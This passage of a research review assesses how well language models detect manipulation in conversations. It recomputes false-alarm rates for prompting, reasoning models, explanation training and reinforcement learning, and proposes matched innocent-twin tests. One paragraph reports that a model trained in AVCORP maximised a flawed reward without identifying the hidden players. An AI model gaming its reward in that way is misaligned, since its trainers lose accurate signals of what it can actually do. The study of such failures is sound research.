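Always answering "yes" would be 69.1% accurate on this set. Intent-aware prompting found 57 more manipulative dialogues than the plain prompt and wrongly flagged 14 more innocent ones. The last column, the share of manipulative dialogues flagged minus the share of innocent ones flagged, rose by only 0.04. Much of the gain therefore came from answering "yes" more often, which raises accuracy when most dialogues are manipulative. Among 1,000 conversations of which 50 were manipulative, the same change in error rates would produce about 5 more correct warnings and 49 more false alarms.

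The researchers also checked the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues, and 82% identified the right manipulator. They didn't check any summaries of innocent dialogues, where a summary could include a hidden aim that nobody had.

In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on conversations among three people. Their 220 dialogues came from the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other out, and about half contained at least one of 11 manipulation techniques. The model first lists what each person says and does, including non-verbal cues and any mismatch between words and behaviour. It then uses this list to decide whether anyone is manipulating the others, and how.

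| Prompt for GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Highest F1 possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Two examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Chain of thought | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| SELF-PERCEPT | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Three of the four published F1 scores are too high for the precision and recall beside them, so the large gain from reasoning in those scores may not be real. If the researchers averaged all three measures over techniques in the same way, F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, shown in the last column. The harmonic means show no clear difference between the plain prompt and SELF-PERCEPT.

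A second table in the paper raises the same doubt. On film dialogues, GPT-4o with SELF-PERCEPT has an overall F1 of 0.47, but its F1 for individual techniques never exceeds 0.15. The prompt with two examples does at least as well on every technique.

SELF-PERCEPT's higher precision may also come from its answer format rather than from better reasoning. Its second stage has the model choose one technique, while the other prompts allow several. A model that gives only its most confident answer will usually have higher precision and lower recall.

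The chain-of-thought prompts in both studies are also a weak test of reasoning, because they told the model to think through the dialogue but output only "yes" or "no", or a list of techniques. Only the intent summaries and the list of behaviours made the model write anything before its answer. A fair comparison would include a prompt that asks for ordinary written reasoning of similar length.

Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two Reddit arguments had changed someone's mind. When the models also saw the original post, asking for an explanation lowered accuracy for three of them, by as much as 5 percentage points, and raised it by about 1 point for OpenAI's o3.

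More specific questions seemed to work better, though definitions of the persuasion strategies could explain much of the gain. Labruna and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.722 when models analysed news articles for six strategies separately, compared with 0.664 for a short yes-or-no prompt. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two figures but describes the better prompt as a single one covering all six strategies, with detailed definitions. Its baseline gave only the names of the strategies.

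### Reasoning models as detectors

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without a special prompt. One of them, o3, clearly beat GPT-4o on SITT's emotional techniques, but results were less encouraging in a study of manipulation in general.

*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several large models on film and courtroom dialogues, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and LLaMA3-70B, an older model without reasoning training. The shares of innocent dialogues flagged as manipulative are calculated from the published scores.

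| Model | Film: accuracy | Film: manipulative flagged | Film: innocent flagged | Court: accuracy | Court: manipulative flagged | Court: innocent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% | 99% | 82% | 62.0% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 96% | 80% | 64.9% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6% | 92% | 64% | 63.0% | 40% | 1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 72.0% | 87% | 61% | 50.5% | 21% | 4% |
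| Always "yes" | 69.1% | 100% | 100% | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more accurate than LLaMA3-70B on film dialogues, but it was worse at telling manipulative dialogues from innocent ones. It flagged nearly everything, including 82% of the innocent dialogues. On courtroom dialogues it made the opposite error and missed 60% of the manipulative ones, though 94% of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. Here it was better than LLaMA3-70B at telling manipulative dialogues from innocent ones.

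The reversal suggests that the models applied a different standard of manipulation in each setting. People expect lawyers to press witnesses, for example, so the models may have treated as normal some exchanges that the annotators counted as manipulative. Reasoning didn't prevent this, so an auditor who used DeepSeek-R1 to compare films with trials would greatly overestimate manipulation in the films and underestimate it in the trials.

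Gao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts on three small models. On film dialogues, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, because its recall dropped from 62% to 15%. The other two models, Phi-3.5-Mini and MiniCPM3-4B, gained about 1 point each. But they report limiting the output to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. If this limit applied to the chain-of-thought tests, the models could not write out any reasoning, and the results show only how sensitive the models were to the prompt's wording.

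These models are all older, and DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA3-70B differ in much more than reasoning. A researcher needs to run the same model with reasoning on and off to isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Theory of mind in reasoning models

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how more reasoning affects models' inferences about what speakers mean. Someone who says "some students passed" usually implies that not all did. With more reasoning, GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open models became less likely to draw this inference, or the similar inference from "or" that only one of two things is true. The models tended to accept the implied meaning early in their reasoning, then reject it because it doesn't strictly follow.

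A literal reading could cause a model to miss influence that works by giving a false impression. A seller who says that some customers have had trouble with a boiler, when all of them have, misleads the buyer without stating anything false. Among the newest models in the study, however, reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 more likely to infer "not all" from "some", and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

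Reasoning generally improved inferences that depend on context, such as interpreting "I wore gloves" as "no" when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" On one set of indirect answers, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 17.5 percentage points. On another, the newer Qwen3.8-27B gained 10.5 points, while the gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were small enough to be chance. This skill matters for detecting consistency tactics because people often agree or refuse indirectly. For example, a detector can't recognise foot-in-the-door if it doesn't interpret "I'm home all weekend anyway" as agreeing to water the plants.

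Tests that ask directly about beliefs and intentions give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On ToMATO, which is the closest to influence detection because it uses conversations, the non-reasoning model did better than its reasoning counterpart in every pair. GPT-4o scored 0.822 and o3 scored 0.817, while Qwen3-8B fell from 0.705 to 0.648 with reasoning on. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states.

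More reasoning also seemed to hurt on HiToM, a set of stories about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,048 tokens. Some of the errors may be answers that the limit cut off.

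The answer options also affected the results. When Gong and colleagues removed them from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. With options, the reasoning models often tried to justify one of them instead of working out the answer. A detector given a list of 58 techniques might do the same. Asking it to describe what each speaker is doing before it sees the list might help, but a similar two-step method improved scores on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks.

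de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost perfectly on classic theory-of-mind stories. The researchers then wrote seven kinds of altered stories, with two examples of each. On five of the seven kinds, Claude earned full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. On the other two kinds, nearly every model failed, with or without reasoning. In one of them, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, although a change in the story had made that answer wrong.

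de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at solving problems they could already solve, and doesn't give them a new ability. The stories are few, but the error is a useful warning. A model that knows the foot-in-the-door script could apply it to any small favour followed by a larger request, even when the listener refused the small favour or a different person asked for it.

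### Training on explanations

Reasoning can also be part of a model's training. Gao and colleagues' method, MentalMAD, uses LLaMA3-70B to write training material for much smaller models. The larger model first generates new dialogues, each by combining and rewriting two existing ones with the same label. It then writes a correct and an incorrect explanation for each dialogue, along with feedback on the incorrect one.

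The small model learns three tasks from this material:

- **Correction:** it reads a wrong answer with its explanation and points out the mistakes.
- **Explanation:** it gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
- **Judgement:** it gives only the yes-or-no answer.

The correction task addresses a problem with explaining why a dialogue is innocent. Such explanations tend to list what is absent, such as threats or guilt, whereas an explanation of why a dialogue is manipulative can point to particular words. A false accusation gives the small model something specific to correct.

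The model trains in three phases, first on all three tasks, then on all but correction, and finally on judgement alone. Each phase minimises the sum of its tasks' losses, so the last phase optimises only the judgement, which is the answer the detector has to give.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on film dialogues, courtroom dialogues and a new dataset, ReaMent, which contains 5,000 dialogues from web videos. Three people labelled each ReaMent dialogue, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The experiments used only the 3,355 dialogues on which all three agreed, so the scores are for the clearer cases.

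With the full method, MiniCPM3-4B was 78.6% accurate on the film dialogue set, 80.0% on the web video set and 91.3% on the courtroom set. It beat all the larger models in the earlier table on each set. The researchers then removed or changed one part of the method at a time and retested the model on web videos, where always answering "yes" is 70.3% accurate.

| Training of MiniCPM3-4B | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
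|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.488 |
| Full method | 79.7% | 0.738 |
| Without the generated dialogues | 76.0% | 0.621 |
| Without the correction task | 76.9% | 0.673 |
| Without the explanation task | 77.8% | 0.715 |
| All tasks together throughout | 76.3% | 0.657 |
| Phases in reverse order | 75.1% | 0.607 |

The reasoning tasks and training phases together raised accuracy by about 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, without generated dialogues. Adding the generated dialogues raised it by almost 4 more. Reversing the order of the phases lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, more than removing either reasoning task did. The test set has 671 dialogues, so a difference of 2 points is about 13 dialogues and could be due to chance.

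Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that MiniCPM3-4B flagged 92% of innocent web-video dialogues after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% after the full method. Its recall fell from 99% to 90%. Removing the correction task lowered precision and raised recall, which fits the idea that correcting false accusations makes a model less likely to accuse. A false-alarm rate of 43% would still be far too high for a system that warns people about their own conversations.

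A separate comparison shows how much extra data achieves by itself. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on courtroom dialogues without any reasoning tasks and increased the training data in three ways:

| Training data for Phi-3.5-Mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 59.1% |
| With duplicates of existing dialogues | 63.5% |
| With dialogues from a simple generation prompt | 64.3% |
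| With MentalMAD's generated dialogues | 66.8% |

Repeating existing dialogues alone produced more than half of the 7.7-point gain. MentalMAD's dialogues led to about five more correct answers than those from the simple prompt, on a test of 208. Three people checked a sample of the generated dialogues. For 11 of the 102 that were supposed to be innocent, at most one of the three thought the label matched the dialogue.

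The full method raised accuracy on this set to 86.1%, 19 points higher than with the generated dialogues alone. This is the best evidence that reasoning in training adds something that extra data does not. But the full method also made three passes through the training material, and repetition helped in the other comparison, so the explanations may not account for all 19 points.

The trained detectors output only "yes" or "no" when tested, without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning improved what they learned in training. None of the three datasets has separate labels for context modification or consistency, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a model recognise low ball.

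### Reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate the answers or explanations it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own, and a program scores them. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) applies GRPO to hateful and propagandistic memes.

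In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a model with 7 billion parameters on theory-of-mind questions. Each answer could earn one point for correct format and one for being right. On a set of stories, accuracy was 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 78.7% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with it. On conversations, the gain over fine-tuning was only about 2 percentage points.

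Four of the eight datasets examined had shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. In HiToM, one rule about where an object was when a particular character left the room gave the right answer 95% of the time. Training on another dataset with shortcuts raised a model's accuracy on that dataset from 62% to about 94%, but lowered it on HiToM from 44% to 35%. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly reports that small models trained by reinforcement learning don't acquire a skill that transfers to new tasks.

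Generated influence dialogues could easily contain shortcuts too. If every foot-in-the-door example ended with a request and every innocent one with small talk, the model could tell them apart by their endings and ignore the earlier favour. Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by having a language model propose rules, then testing those rules on held-out examples. They treated a rule as a likely shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. A researcher could run this check on matched dialogues before training on them.

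The scoring rule can create another shortcut. *AVCORP* (2026) trains a model to work out which players in a group are secretly "Evil". One of its original rewards gave full marks if the model considered both possibilities for every player and chose one, whether or not the choice was right. The model maximized this reward and one other without identifying the Evil players, so the researchers replaced both with rewards that compared its choices with the true roles. A detector rewarded for thorough accounts of each speaker's motives could similarly learn to write thorough but wrong ones.

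### Invented motives

Prompting a model to reason about hidden motives may lead it to find them where there are none. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that a chain-of-thought prompt without examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on film dialogues from 73.9% to 72.4%. The published scores imply that the share of innocent dialogues it flagged as manipulative rose from about 73% to 77%. The researchers read its explanations and found that it mistook informal or fragmented speech for manipulation and treated neutral or vague replies as suspicious.

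Examples with reasoning written by people seemed to help GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose to 77.8%, and it flagged only about 43% of innocent dialogues. However, judging from the scores, 61% of the dialogues in this test were manipulative, compared with about 68% in the others, so the test sets may have differed.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which a model's explanation treats harmless details as evidence of manipulation. In a garbled transcript from a web video, two people arrange a visit. A version of Phi-3.5-Mini trained on explanations, but not with the full method, labelled the dialogue manipulative because it interpreted a reminder of something in the past as an attempt to induce guilt, thanks as emotional pressure, and a change of subject as a way to lower resistance. Each of these could be part of a tactic, but nothing in the dialogue shows that any of them was.

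The model trained with the full method correctly classified the dialogue as innocent. But its output described the phrase "stupid cow" as possible playful banter, which is also a guess about motive, so the correct label doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

An example from Khanna and colleagues is harder to judge. Three *Survivor* contestants talk about a puzzle that one of them has solved, and the others laugh, smile and praise the solver. GPT-4o listed "fear-based urgency" as a behaviour of one of the people giving praise, and the researchers counted its final answer of "manipulative" as correct. Even if that label is right, the text offers little evidence of fear-based urgency.

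Matched dialogues can measure this problem. A researcher would give the same model each tactic and its innocent twin, once with reasoning off and once with it on. Suppose that there are 200 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Tactics flagged | Innocent twins flagged | F1 | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 100 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning on | 160 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

F1 rises because the model finds 60 more tactics, but it becomes slightly worse at telling tactics from innocent conversations. A test without the matched innocent conversations would show only the higher recall.

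The researcher could also ask the model to quote the words that show the speaker's motive, then check whether the same words appear in the innocent twin. In the low-ball pair, "there are sixty of them" appears in both versions, so the quotation alone can't justify the label. The model would have to point out that the listener had already agreed.

Kou and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at several points and asked for an answer each time. For models with visible reasoning, this method could show when an invented motive appears. If a model calls an innocent twin harmless after 100 tokens and manipulative after 1,000, the researcher can read the text in between to find the step where it went wrong. If the answer is "manipulative" from the start, longer reasoning didn't cause the false alarm, and the prompt or the training data is a more likely source.
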